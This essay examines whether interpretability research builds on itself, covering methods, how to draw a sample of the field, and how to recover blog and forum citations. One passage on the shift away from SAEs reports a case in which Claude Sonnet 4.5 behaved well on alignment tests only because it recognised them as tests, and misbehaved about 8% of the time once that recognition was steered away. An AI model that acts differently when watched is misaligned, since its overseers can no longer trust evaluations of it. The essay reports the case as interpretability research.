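# Measuring Whether Interpretability Research Builds on Itself

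## What it would mean for interpretability to accumulate

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained models. Developers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and people cannot simply read what the model has learned from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights encode and how that produces the model's behaviour. Much of the recent work is called mechanistic interpretability, which roughly means studying a model's internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs.

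*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and projected 300 to 500 a year by 2027. But publishing more papers doesn't necessarily mean producing more knowledge. In *From Papers to Progress*, Cusati and Brown (2026) used survey responses from 280 software-engineering researchers to describe a productive field that struggles to connect and extend its own results. In their account, claims are buried in prose, the reasons for choosing a method are lost as papers cite one another, nobody tracks which claims later work has overturned, and careers reward novelty over consolidation. The respondents were self-selected and work in a different field from interpretability, but none of these problems is specific to software.

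Cumulativeness is the degree to which later work in a field depends on earlier results, methods or artifacts that still hold up. An artifact here is a released research product other than a text, such as a software library, a dataset or a set of trained weights. Fifty papers that rest on a result that turns out to be false don't make a field more cumulative, and neither does a sound result that nobody uses.

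### What interpretability researchers produce

Some of the output consists of findings, which are claims about models. One well-known finding is about induction heads. An attention head is a component of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. Given the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B because certain heads look for an earlier A and others attend to whatever came after it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this case to illustrate a causal explanation of a model.

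Most methods for reaching such findings work on activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes an input.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

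Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an internal activation. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the answer depends on information in that activation.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. A common way to choose the direction is to take the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts.

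A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task inside the model. The heads behind the ABABA prediction form a small circuit. Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by whether it reproduces the full model's performance on a set of test inputs.

Early interpretability work found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. If *h* is the activations, *z* the strengths of the features and *D* the matrix of feature directions, the SAE is trained so that *h* ≈ *Dz* with most entries of *z* equal to zero. The standard version minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size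 of *z*.

A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation instead of a state. It takes the input to one component of the model and predicts that component's output using a small number of active features, so the features describe what the component does.

Researchers can also reuse tools such as libraries and dictionaries. Libraries let them read and overwrite activations with a few lines of code. Dictionaries are the released weights of SAEs or similar networks, and each works only for the model whose activations it learned from. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points to Gemma Scope, made for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, made for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

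### Findings, methods and tools can accumulate separately

Findings accumulate when later researchers use an earlier claim as a premise and the claim holds up. Methods accumulate when a new technique starts from an older one and fixes or extends it. Tools accumulate when people keep running the code and loading the weights.

With SAEs, the method carries over from one team to the next better than the findings do. Many teams have adopted and refined the training method, but Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their random initialization, often share fewer than half of their features. A team can therefore reuse its predecessors' method and code in full and still find a set of features that doesn't match the published one. Some findings do carry over, since frequent and semantically clear features are more stable.

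A series of techniques from 2026 follows the same pattern. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by averaging, over many positions in text, a measure of how sensitive later computation is to those layers. A variant called the R-lens changed how that sensitivity is calculated. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then kept the R-lens improvement and added a step that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readouts. Their J++ lens can replace the J-lens wherever it was in use, and they released the code and the fitted lenses. They ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments. Even so, the later methods built on the earlier ones within a single year, without requiring any earlier claim about a particular model to be true.

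Findings face their own obstacle because models go out of date, and a circuit in one model may not exist in the next. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers the objection that this hardly matters if automated methods can find the circuits afresh each time. It replies that an account of what makes two models alike would still be worth having, partly as a marker of progress. In the field the objection describes, methods and tools could be highly cumulative while findings started again from zero with every model release.

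Disagreement can also keep findings from accumulating. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024), that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both looked credible. Later researchers can cite both, but they can't safely build on either until someone works out which explanation is correct.

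### Accumulation, replacement or youth

On the accumulation hypothesis, the field builds on itself, but its visible turnover hides this. Each new SAE design fixes a known defect in an older one. For example, the standard penalty on feature strength makes SAEs underestimate how strong features are, so one variant decides whether a feature is on separately from estimating its strength, and another drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features. The longer history in Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) also fits the hypothesis. A first "wave", from about 2012 to 2021, established that networks contain interpretable structure and ran into the problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings. A second wave, from 2022, tried to solve this problem with sparse dictionaries. The second wave therefore depended on the first for its problem, even where none of the earlier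 techniques survived.

Sparse coding, however, came from neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers had developed it since the 1990s, and Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Such borrowing is cumulative for science as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability research builds on itself.

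The replacement hypothesis holds that methods succeed one another and little carries over beyond vocabulary. SAEs are the strongest case for it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then deprioritised them. The team cites a case at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on alignment tests because it was good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for that recognition, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort the field had put into them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term effort to decompose models into interpretable parts and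 towards nearer-term safety work. Barez and colleagues add that new SAE designs appear faster than anyone studies and replicates the existing ones.

The two laboratories' change in priorities is evidence of what they expect to be productive, but only indirect evidence of what they kept from earlier work. The DeepMind team still rates SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, and it says that interpretability researchers' skills and tools transfer well to the new work. Skills complicate the replacement hypothesis because new work does build on them, yet they are very hard to count.

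According to the young-field hypothesis, the turnover is real but doesn't mean much, because new fields try many approaches, abandon most of them, and consolidate later. Given the growth figures above, a large part of the literature is probably too recent for anyone to have built on it yet. Sharkey rejects one version of this view in the title of a post, because a field that inherited a paradigm was never without one, but also allows that mechanistic interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a part of machine learning. The field's age depends on when one takes it to have begun. Defenders of the hypothesis can excuse any result by saying it is too early to tell. The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts that cumulativeness will rise as the field ages.

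A dependent is a software project that needs another package to run. A replication is an attempt to reproduce a published result. An extension is new work that adds to an earlier result.

| Trace | Accumulation | Replacement | Young field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Papers go on using and extending old results for years | Citations to a method collapse when its successor arrives, leaving background mentions | Early work fades fast; later work lasts longer |
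| Code | New projects depend on a few long-lived libraries | Each method brings its own code, which its makers then abandon | Many libraries appear and most die, while dependents gather around the survivors |
| Dictionaries | Outside teams load released weights for new studies | Reuse stops once a newer design appears | Reuse starts low and rises as teams settle on shared models and formats |
| Replications | Attempts are common, mostly succeed, and lead to extensions | Attempts are rare or fail, and the field moves on regardless | Attempts are rare at first, then grow and weed out weak claims |

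A single snapshot can hardly separate replacement from the field's youth, since both would produce short-lived methods and few replications today. Separating them requires data over time or a comparison with other machine-learning subfields at a similar age. Each dictionary belongs to one model, so people will stop loading it when that model falls out of use, even in a cumulative field. A better measure is how much of a dictionary's design is reused in the next one. According to Barez and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2, made for the later Gemma 3 models, uses the same type of SAE as the original Gemma Scope, so that part of the design carried over even though the weights did not.

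The hypotheses may also each be right about something different. Nothing prevents libraries from accumulating while findings turn over.

### Why every trace is indirect

Researchers can only infer how much one piece of work depends on another from reference lists, download logs and code. This evidence can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the dependence.

Citations, downloads and lists of software dependencies can overstate how much later work depends on earlier work. An author may cite a paper out of courtesy, or because a reviewer asked for it. A thousand downloads of a dictionary may come from one university course, or from a script that fetches the same file every night. A project can go on listing a library it no longer calls. A subtler problem, which Cusati and Brown describe in software engineering, is that carefully qualified findings turn into unqualified facts as later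 papers repeat them. Those papers do depend on the original work, but for a claim it never supported.

Citations also miss some of the earlier work that researchers use. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide to the field, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied the technique in 2020. Anyone who learned patching from the guide and cited accordingly was building on the 2020 work without crediting it. The problem is worse for negative results, because a team that reads about a failed experiment and drops a similar plan has used the earlier work well but leaves no record of having done so.

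Missing citations are also hard to interpret because a citation graph, the network of links from works to the works they cite, has the same gap whether researchers reinvented an idea or used it without credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers under the mechanistic label kept reinventing probing and other existing tools. Some of those newcomers may have absorbed the older ideas second hand, in which case the field was accumulating but failing to give credit. Others may have worked everything out from scratch, in which case it was not accumulating.

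### Cumulativeness, outside impact and usefulness

Cumulativeness is about how interpretability research contributes to later interpretability research. This is separate from whether it influences other fields or helps anyone build a safer or better model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls a work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards goals outside interpretability, and argues that the field should adopt evaluation criteria based on practical results.

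A work can score high on one measure and low on the other. Orgad and colleagues place a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues among works that recommended no specific action. That paper proposed that certain layers of a language model behave like a memory that matches patterns to stored content. The idea motivated later research on where models store facts and how to edit them, long before it was useful. The steering fix for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful immediately, whether or not later studies build on it.

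Outside impact can mislead in the same way. If every interpretability paper inspired one engineer elsewhere but no interpretability researcher used it again, the field would look influential and accumulate nothing. A raw citation total combines citations from inside and outside the field, so it is of little use until someone has decided which citing papers are interpretability research.

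## Deciding which works count as interpretability

Measuring how far interpretability research builds on itself first requires a list of interpretability works. The list determines which citations count as accumulation and which as outside influence, so two researchers with different lists can reach different answers from the same citations.

### What the label covers

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability." Two are technical. The narrower one covers research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a model, and the broader one covers any research that describes a model's internals. The other two are about people. Some researchers use the term for one particular community's work, and others use it for all interpretability research. A stricter technical definition requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. An explanation based on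 induction heads would fail it, because it covers only one step on that path.

Barez and colleagues use a definition close to the causal one. They count an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and supports a causal claim by intervening on them, for example through patching or steering. The table applies that rule and two looser ones to some common kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Internals plus causal claims | Any study of internals | All interpretability |
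|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | In | In | In |
| A probe whose direction researchers then use for steering | In | In | In |
| A probe alone | Out | In | In |
| Saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect an output | Out | Out | In |
| Training-data attribution, which traces behaviour back to training examples | Out | Out | In |

Barez and colleagues don't follow the rule strictly when choosing what to survey. They cover training-data attribution because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis. They cover causal abstraction, which matches a model's computation to a simpler causal diagram, only briefly, even though they consider it arguably mechanistic. A sample drawn from their bibliography would therefore differ somewhat from the field they define. They also include work from the 1980s and 1990s in the field's history, long before the term existed,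 so the choice of starting year also affects which works count.

### Four ways to draw the sample

A keyword search takes the least work, but it makes interpretability look like a very small field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 23 publications for 2024, up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. For 2024, they also found 960 for "interpretable machine learning" and 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". Those broader phrases bring in plenty of work that never looks inside a model, but 23 is clearly too low. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* labeled 27 papers from 2024 as mechanistic interpretability at just five conferences. That study used software to pick out key phrases, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable, but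 a large index should still contain more of these papers than five conferences do.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name two ways the search fails. "Exclusion" means missing work that appeared only on blogs and relevant papers that don't use the phrase, perhaps because their authors don't know it. "Broadness" means picking up papers on mechanisms in other sciences. Most of their results from PubMed, a medical database, were of this kind, including one paper that modelled a brain tumour. In Scopus, another large index, the phrase alone returned more works than the phrase combined with "machine learning", and they attribute the difference to broadness. Adding "machine learning" removes some irrelevant papers, but it can't recover relevant ones that never used the original phrase.

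Inclusion rules based on content avoid some of this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) includes work from 2018 onwards on language models, vision transformers and related architectures if it uses methods such as circuit analysis, SAEs or steering vectors. Preprints and technical reports qualify if they contain tools or empirical analysis, but purely surface-level explanations and non-technical position papers don't. A paper can qualify without the word "mechanistic", although it still has to appear in their search of Google Scholar and a preprint server.

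Sawant and Krejčí concentrated on 2025 and 2026 and kept earlier work when it introduced concepts or methods that current research uses. This is sensible in a guide to today's methods, but it would spoil a study of cumulativeness. If a sample leaves out abandoned work and every old paper in it is still in use, the field will look cumulative whether or not it is.

Conference tracks are a second source, and their advantage is that authors usually choose the label themselves. ACL, a leading conference on natural language processing, introduced a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. A sample from that track contains no forum posts. It also contains little of the newer mechanistic work because, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops. Restricting a sample to main conference papers causes a similar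 problem. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* does this and acknowledges that leaving out workshops may undercount young topics.

Researchers can train a text classifier on papers that have such labels, as Mosbach and colleagues did with conference tracks, and use it to label the rest. The classifier doesn't depend on a single phrase, but the gaps in its training labels affect its results. A classifier trained only on ACL papers may miss a forum post about the same method.

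Language models can also screen abstracts from written instructions, though people still need to check the results. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of a different topic, used a model-assisted screen on 596 abstracts from one search. The screen proposed 305 for inclusion, and the reviewers read those and kept 65. The other 291 kept the screen's classification, so any relevant papers among them stayed out.

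The fourth method, which reviewers call snowballing, starts from a set of seed papers. Researchers add relevant works that the seeds cite or that cite the seeds, then repeat the process with each new batch until they find no more. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024) began with 93 papers and added 15, then 15 more, then 3, then none, for a total of 126. The method is especially useful where terminology is inconsistent. In *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies* (2023), Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues repeated an existing software-engineering review by searching a database for seeds and snowballing from them. They found about 30% more relevant studies than the original review. They also cite earlier evidence that the result depends heavily on the choice of seeds.

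Snowballing finds each new paper through a citation that connects it to the others, so it misses work with no such connection. This matters much more here than in an ordinary review, because isolated work would be evidence against accumulation. Snowballing is a good way to find candidates, but if it is the only source, the citation graph will be well connected because of how the papers were selected.

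### Two communities and the work they repeated

The choice of sample matters so much in this field because two groups of researchers studied the same kind of model with little contact. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers in natural language processing were publishing focused analyses of neural models by 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The mechanistic community began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined its name in a series of posts starting in March 2020, to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which faced growing scepticism.

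The approach was new in computer vision, but when it moved to language models in 2021, its goals and methods continued what the older community was already doing. Many newcomers had trained outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and often came because they were concerned about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this community was growing, and popular guides for its new members often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

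Complaints about reinvented tools began once mechanistic researchers started publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and improved baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the older community was interested in sparse encodings by 2018, well before SAEs became popular among mechanistic researchers.

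Most of these complaints are social media posts from one side of the dispute, and they can't establish how common rediscovery was. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with advances. For example, earlier studies had described individual attention heads, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact.

Sampling only one community hides the split. Suppose, for illustration, that the newer community's papers contain 1,000 references to interpretability research, 900 to one another and 100 to the older community's papers. A sample of both communities would show that the newer one seldom draws on the older. In a sample of the newer community alone, those 100 would be counted as references to outside fields, along with references to neuroscience or statistics. The field would then look small and self-contained, with members who build steadily on one another's work.

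Even a complete sample can make rediscovery look like progress. When a team works out a known method from scratch and publishes it, later papers cite that team and build on its work. But the team didn't build on the original discovery, so the field has done the same work twice, and citation totals don't show the duplication.

In *Scale-Free Identity*, Lietz (2024) documents how many physicists who began studying social networks after 1998 did not acknowledge earlier research on the subject. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a model in which well-connected nodes attract more new links, unaware that Derek de Solla Price had described that mechanism decades earlier. Within ten years, their paper was among the ten most cited in physics.

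A missing citation can mean that someone rediscovered an idea or that they used it without credit, so establishing rediscovery requires other evidence. One clue is whether the later work repeats mistakes that the earlier literature had corrected. By 2019, language-processing researchers had shown that probes need proper baselines. A team that reinvented probing would be more likely to omit these baselines than a team that learned it second hand, which would probably have picked up some of that advice. This evidence is only suggestive, because second-hand accounts also lose details.

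Barez and colleagues describe scattered groups that have since converged under the mechanistic label, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many language-processing researchers adopted it to show they were part of the conversation. Part of the rapid growth in papers with the label is therefore probably older research under a new name, which complicates keyword counts over time. A sample based on the phrase would also make that research look newer than it is.

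### Estimating how much the sample misses

Two independent searches allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. The method comes from counting animals: researchers catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to literature searches. Let *A* and *B* be the number of works on the two lists, *M* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the searches are independent and every work is equally easy to find, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be close to the share of the whole field on the first, so *M*/*B* ≈ *A*/*N*. Rearranging gives:

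*N* ≈ *A* × *B* / *M*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database search finds 400 works and a separate search of conference programmes finds 300, with 150 on both lists. The estimated total is about 400 × 300 / 150 = 800. The two lists contain 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 different works, so they cover about 69% of the field and miss about 250. Webster and Kemp's refined formulas give 253 missing works with a standard deviation of 37, but that margin is meaningful only if the assumptions hold.

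Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, tried the method on two 2007 reviews of algorithms for finding communities in networks. One cited 43 relevant papers, the other cited 55, and 20 appeared in both, which implies a total of 118, give or take 14. A much longer review in 2010 listed 112 papers from before 2008. The agreement is encouraging, but this is a single test, and Loe and Jensen carefully chose two reviews that came out in the same year and did not draw on each other.

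The estimate is wrong when the lists depend on each other. If the second team in the invented example had borrowed from the first team's list, the overlap might have been 240 instead of 150. The formula would then give a total of 500, and the teams would believe their 460 works covered 92% of the field when they covered only 58%. Lists from separate communities cause the opposite error. An ACL track and a mechanistic reading list may overlap very little because their compilers read different things, and the formula then overestimates the total.

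Researchers can't test for this dependence directly with only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count disease cases with the same method, recommends at least three sources for this reason.

Webster and Kemp warn that the worst failure occurs when both searches miss the same kind of work. Suppose the invented field also contains 400 forum posts that neither search could reach. The overlap doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 800, but the true total is 1,200 and actual coverage is 46%. Two databases that omit blogs would produce this error, as would two reading lists that start in 2021. To report the estimate honestly, researchers would state which kinds of work the searches could have found and limit the figure to those.

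### A procedure for drawing the sample

1. Write down the boundary before calculating any results. The reviewers in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) drafted a screening manual, revised it after a trial round, and finalised it before formal screening began. Human and language-model screeners also gave one main reason for each exclusion. For interpretability, the rules should cover difficult cases such as probes without interventions. They should judge the work, with its authors' community recorded as a separate label, so that citations between the two groups remain visible.

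2. Collect candidates by several methods. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes a literature graph for mechanistic interpretability, combines papers from the open database OpenAlex with research blogs that academic databases don't index. Snowballing can then extend the collection, provided that the sample keeps relevant works with no citation links to the rest.

3. Label a test set by hand. It should include both communities, several publication years and some forum posts, and at least two people should label it independently. The test gives two figures: the share of relevant works that the search found, and the share of selected works that are relevant. Wohlin and colleagues describe an existing approach that keeps revising a search until it finds at least 80% of a hand-collected set. The final test needs works that played no part in those revisions. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* concedes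 this point about its own check, because its reviewers had developed their search terms from studies they already knew they had missed.

4. Calculate every result under a narrow and a broad boundary. The narrow one could require study of internals plus causal claims, and the broad one could admit all interpretability research. Wohlin and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of borderline works so that others can judge them for themselves. If a measure of cumulativeness is high under the narrow boundary and much lower under the broad one, the likely explanation is a group that builds on its own work and neglects its neighbours'.

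## Finding the blog posts and forum research that citation databases miss

After drawing the sample, researchers need to know which of its works cite which. Citation databases cover journal and conference papers fairly well, but much interpretability research is grey literature: blog posts, forum posts, research threads and web articles published outside journals, conferences and preprint servers. If a database leaves out one of these works, it also loses the connection between the earlier research that work cites and the later research that cites it, so the field looks less cumulative than it is.

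### Why researchers publish there

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own site, Transformer Circuits. Other researchers post on their labs' blogs, the discussion forum LessWrong, or the Alignment Forum, a curated site for work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), alignment researchers spread their ideas over many media partly to exchange them faster, but newcomers struggle to navigate the resulting literature.

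Format also affects where research is published. Distill was an online journal for interactive articles, and early work on circuits appeared there. When its editors suspended it, they predicted that most people writing such articles would publish them themselves, since this is quick and allows interactive diagrams (Distill, 2021). The preprint server arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, took only PDFs at the time. Anthropic's 2025 papers on circuit tracing, a method for mapping the steps between a prompt and a model's answer, came out as web pages with interactive diagrams. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was delighted neither was a PDF (Willison, 2025).

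Some results are also too small or tentative for a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* series, where Ayonrinde and Lindsey published the J++ lens, includes minor points that the team says it will probably never write up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts "informal research updates" on LessWrong, and the fifth is among the posts listed under Conmy.

### What a database does with a web article

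Often a citation database has no record of the article. In *OpenAlex*, Borrego and Urbano (2025) examined the database of that name, which holds about 271 million works, and found that it drops any reference to a work it doesn't index. Web of Science and Scopus keep such references as secondary entries, though a search won't return them. Borrego and Urbano cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications for which OpenAlex held 586 million references and Web of Science held 725 million. Grey literature accounts for only part of that gap.

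Even if a blog post has an OpenAlex record, its references may be missing, since 64% of OpenAlex records have none attached. The most cited of these is a manual for the programming language R, which lists nine references that OpenAlex doesn't show. A blog post with missing references could collect citations and still appear to build on no earlier work. The missing references would also distort its disruption index, which depends on whether later papers cite a work together with its references.

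A missing citation link doesn't prove that the cited work was grey literature. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports a manual check in which 39% of the missing references pointed to works that OpenAlex did index.

Semantic Scholar, another large database, relies partly on software that extracts references from PDFs, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023). That software can't process an article that exists only as a web page. *S2ORC* (2019), which describes a research corpus drawn from Semantic Scholar, states that the extraction tools are also not optimised for PDFs of reports, slides and other documents that aren't papers.

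A database may also receive a broken reference. *SemRF* (2026) lists Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* twice, once with its web address and once with a volume, issue and page number, as if the site were a printed journal. Google Scholar crawls the web and picks up some posts, but according to a discussion titled *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, it was retrieving the wrong titles.

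Finally, a database may have two records for the same work. *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's 2022 study of how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, exists both as a web article and as a preprint. In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cited the web address and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* cited the preprint. Unless the database merges the two records, each gets only some of the citations.

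Publication dates can also be wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes SAEs with up to 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, went online in May 2024, but the arXiv copy dates from May 2026. In a citation graph that used the arXiv date, papers from the two years in between would appear to cite it before it was published.

### Three attempts to collect the missing work

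In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues assembled a corpus of alignment research with 707 arXiv papers on alignment, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 49 Distill articles. They also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, mainly for comparison.

The ratio of three Alignment Forum posts to every arXiv paper probably doesn't hold for interpretability. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, and interpretability is mostly experimental. Their list of sources also doesn't name Transformer Circuits.

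A gap in collection can easily look like a change in the field. In the first version of the corpus, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section. With the new papers added, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum count. The classifier was only moderately accurate, scoring an alignment paper higher than another AI paper about three times in four.

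The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which volunteers at the StampyAI project maintain, grew out of that corpus. It contains 14,271 documents, fewer than before because it includes only selected LessWrong posts. Its sources include Transformer Circuits and Distill. Besides the text, it records votes, comment counts, modification dates and the titles in each document's bibliography, which are all useful for tracing influence. Keeping it current has been hard. One snapshot of the file history of the public copy, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, shows no changes for nine months, and in 2026 a contributor called that copy out of date and pointed people to the collection code instead. The citation that the dataset's page asks users to copy also gives the wrong preprint number for the paper by Kirchner and colleagues.

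In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety released a third collection on LessWrong. It began with about 350 papers that Anthropic's model Claude had found through searches and existing lists. The newcomer then gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read and summarised the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as safety research. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator acknowledges that this approach underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv copy. The second stage also required a work's own reference list to be on record, so a web article without one would stay out even if every paper in the database cited it.

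Readers soon asked about the missing posts. Hoagy, a former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits, suggested adding that site and Distill. The creator replied that the database already had most Transformer Circuits papers, which were also on arXiv, but lacked two of them and had nothing from Distill. Hoagy had overlooked the arXiv copies because they had "~0 cites".

Most of these papers got into the database through their arXiv copies, but ranking them by citations to those copies would put some of the field's best-known work near the bottom. Distill's articles were missing only because the search relied on arXiv. They aren't strictly grey literature, since Distill was a journal with editors and reviewers, and its articles have DOIs, the permanent identifiers that databases use.

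### Should authors put their posts on arXiv?

Some forum members have urged authors to upload their better posts to arXiv. Google Scholar would then list the work, people outside the forums would find it, and its public citation count would grow and attract more readers. One supporter described a forum post that became a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise for it. The paper received 7 citations in its first year on arXiv and about 50 more afterwards. Two posts that the same person later converted into papers had no recorded citations after about a year.

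Converting a post can take less than an hour if it already reads like a paper, but one author logged 89 hours on rewriting, figures and references. Moderators can also reject the result. They rejected Neel Nanda's post on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, when he submitted it as a printed web page. They also rejected a version typeset like an academic paper, even though other forum members considered it solid machine-learning research.

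Even the advocates thought most posts didn't belong on arXiv, so short updates and failed experiments would still not appear there. Uploading a copy also creates the second record described above, and people who already know the web version may keep citing it.

An easier partial fix is to add a few lines of hidden metadata giving each page's title, author and date. In the discussion *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the owner of gwern.net says this was enough to get the site's pages into Google Scholar. The owner still occasionally has to merge duplicate entries by hand.

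### Recovering the links

Since authors won't fix all this, anyone measuring the field has to repair the citation graph, roughly as follows.

1. Extract web addresses from the papers in the sample. Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026), in *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, labelled 2,338 addresses by hand in 200 arXiv papers and tested how well software recovered them from different file formats. Plain text from a PDF missed many, because the address often sits in a hidden layer behind the visible words, and line breaks can split the ones that do appear. The best results came from combining the PDF's text and hidden layer with the LaTeX source, the file in which the authors wrote the paper. Obadage and colleagues also warn that language models may invent plausible addresses.

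Searching only for web addresses misses some citations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) cites the 2025 circuit-tracing paper by the name of the site, with no address, so the search should also include site names and known titles. It should treat different addresses for one post as the same, since LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the viewer site GreaterWrong can all display it. Saving a dated copy of each page keeps it available if the link later stops working.

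2. Match posts to later papers. Titles are a poor guide. Kirchner and colleagues announced their corpus on the Alignment Forum as *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* alignment research, which shares few words with the paper's title, although the post repeats sentences from the abstract. Comparing authors and passages of text would catch this pair. Many posts also link directly to the paper, and those links are the best evidence. A person should check the uncertain matches.

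3. Merge the versions into one entry, dated by the earliest. Each citing paper then counts once, so the double listing in *SemRF* becomes a single citation. Not every related post is a version, however. Jermyn lists a LessWrong post that introduces both of the 2025 circuit-tracing papers, and merging it with them would turn two papers into one. It is better to record it as a companion piece. The merged entry should also keep the text of every version, because, as Hoagy points out, the web pages on Transformer Circuits contain many results that the arXiv copies lack.

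4. Collect the links between posts. LessWrong helps by listing, under each post, later posts and comments that link to it. These lists need cleaning. The post that urged authors to use arXiv has eleven entries, of which four are comments and two are the same weekly digest on two different forums. That leaves five other posts.

5. Decide which links count as citations. A link may lead to a result the author relies on, but it may equally explain a term, recommend some reading or make a joke. The type of post matters too. In a thread on *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, one reply compares posts variously to unreviewed papers, news reports and textbook chapters. A workable rule is to count a link only if it appears in the body of a research post and points to research that the post uses, tests or extends. Two people should apply the rule to the same set of links, to see whether they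 agree.

Reading a random selection of reference lists by hand at the end also helps estimate how many citations to grey literature the procedure still misses.

### Whether the posts should count

Blog posts and forum research are worth counting because other research builds on them. Templeton and colleagues give only an overview of how they trained their SAEs and refer readers to the April 2024 *Circuits Updates* for the details. Without that update, the citation graph is missing a source that one of the field's best-known papers depends on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also cites an informal update from January 2025.

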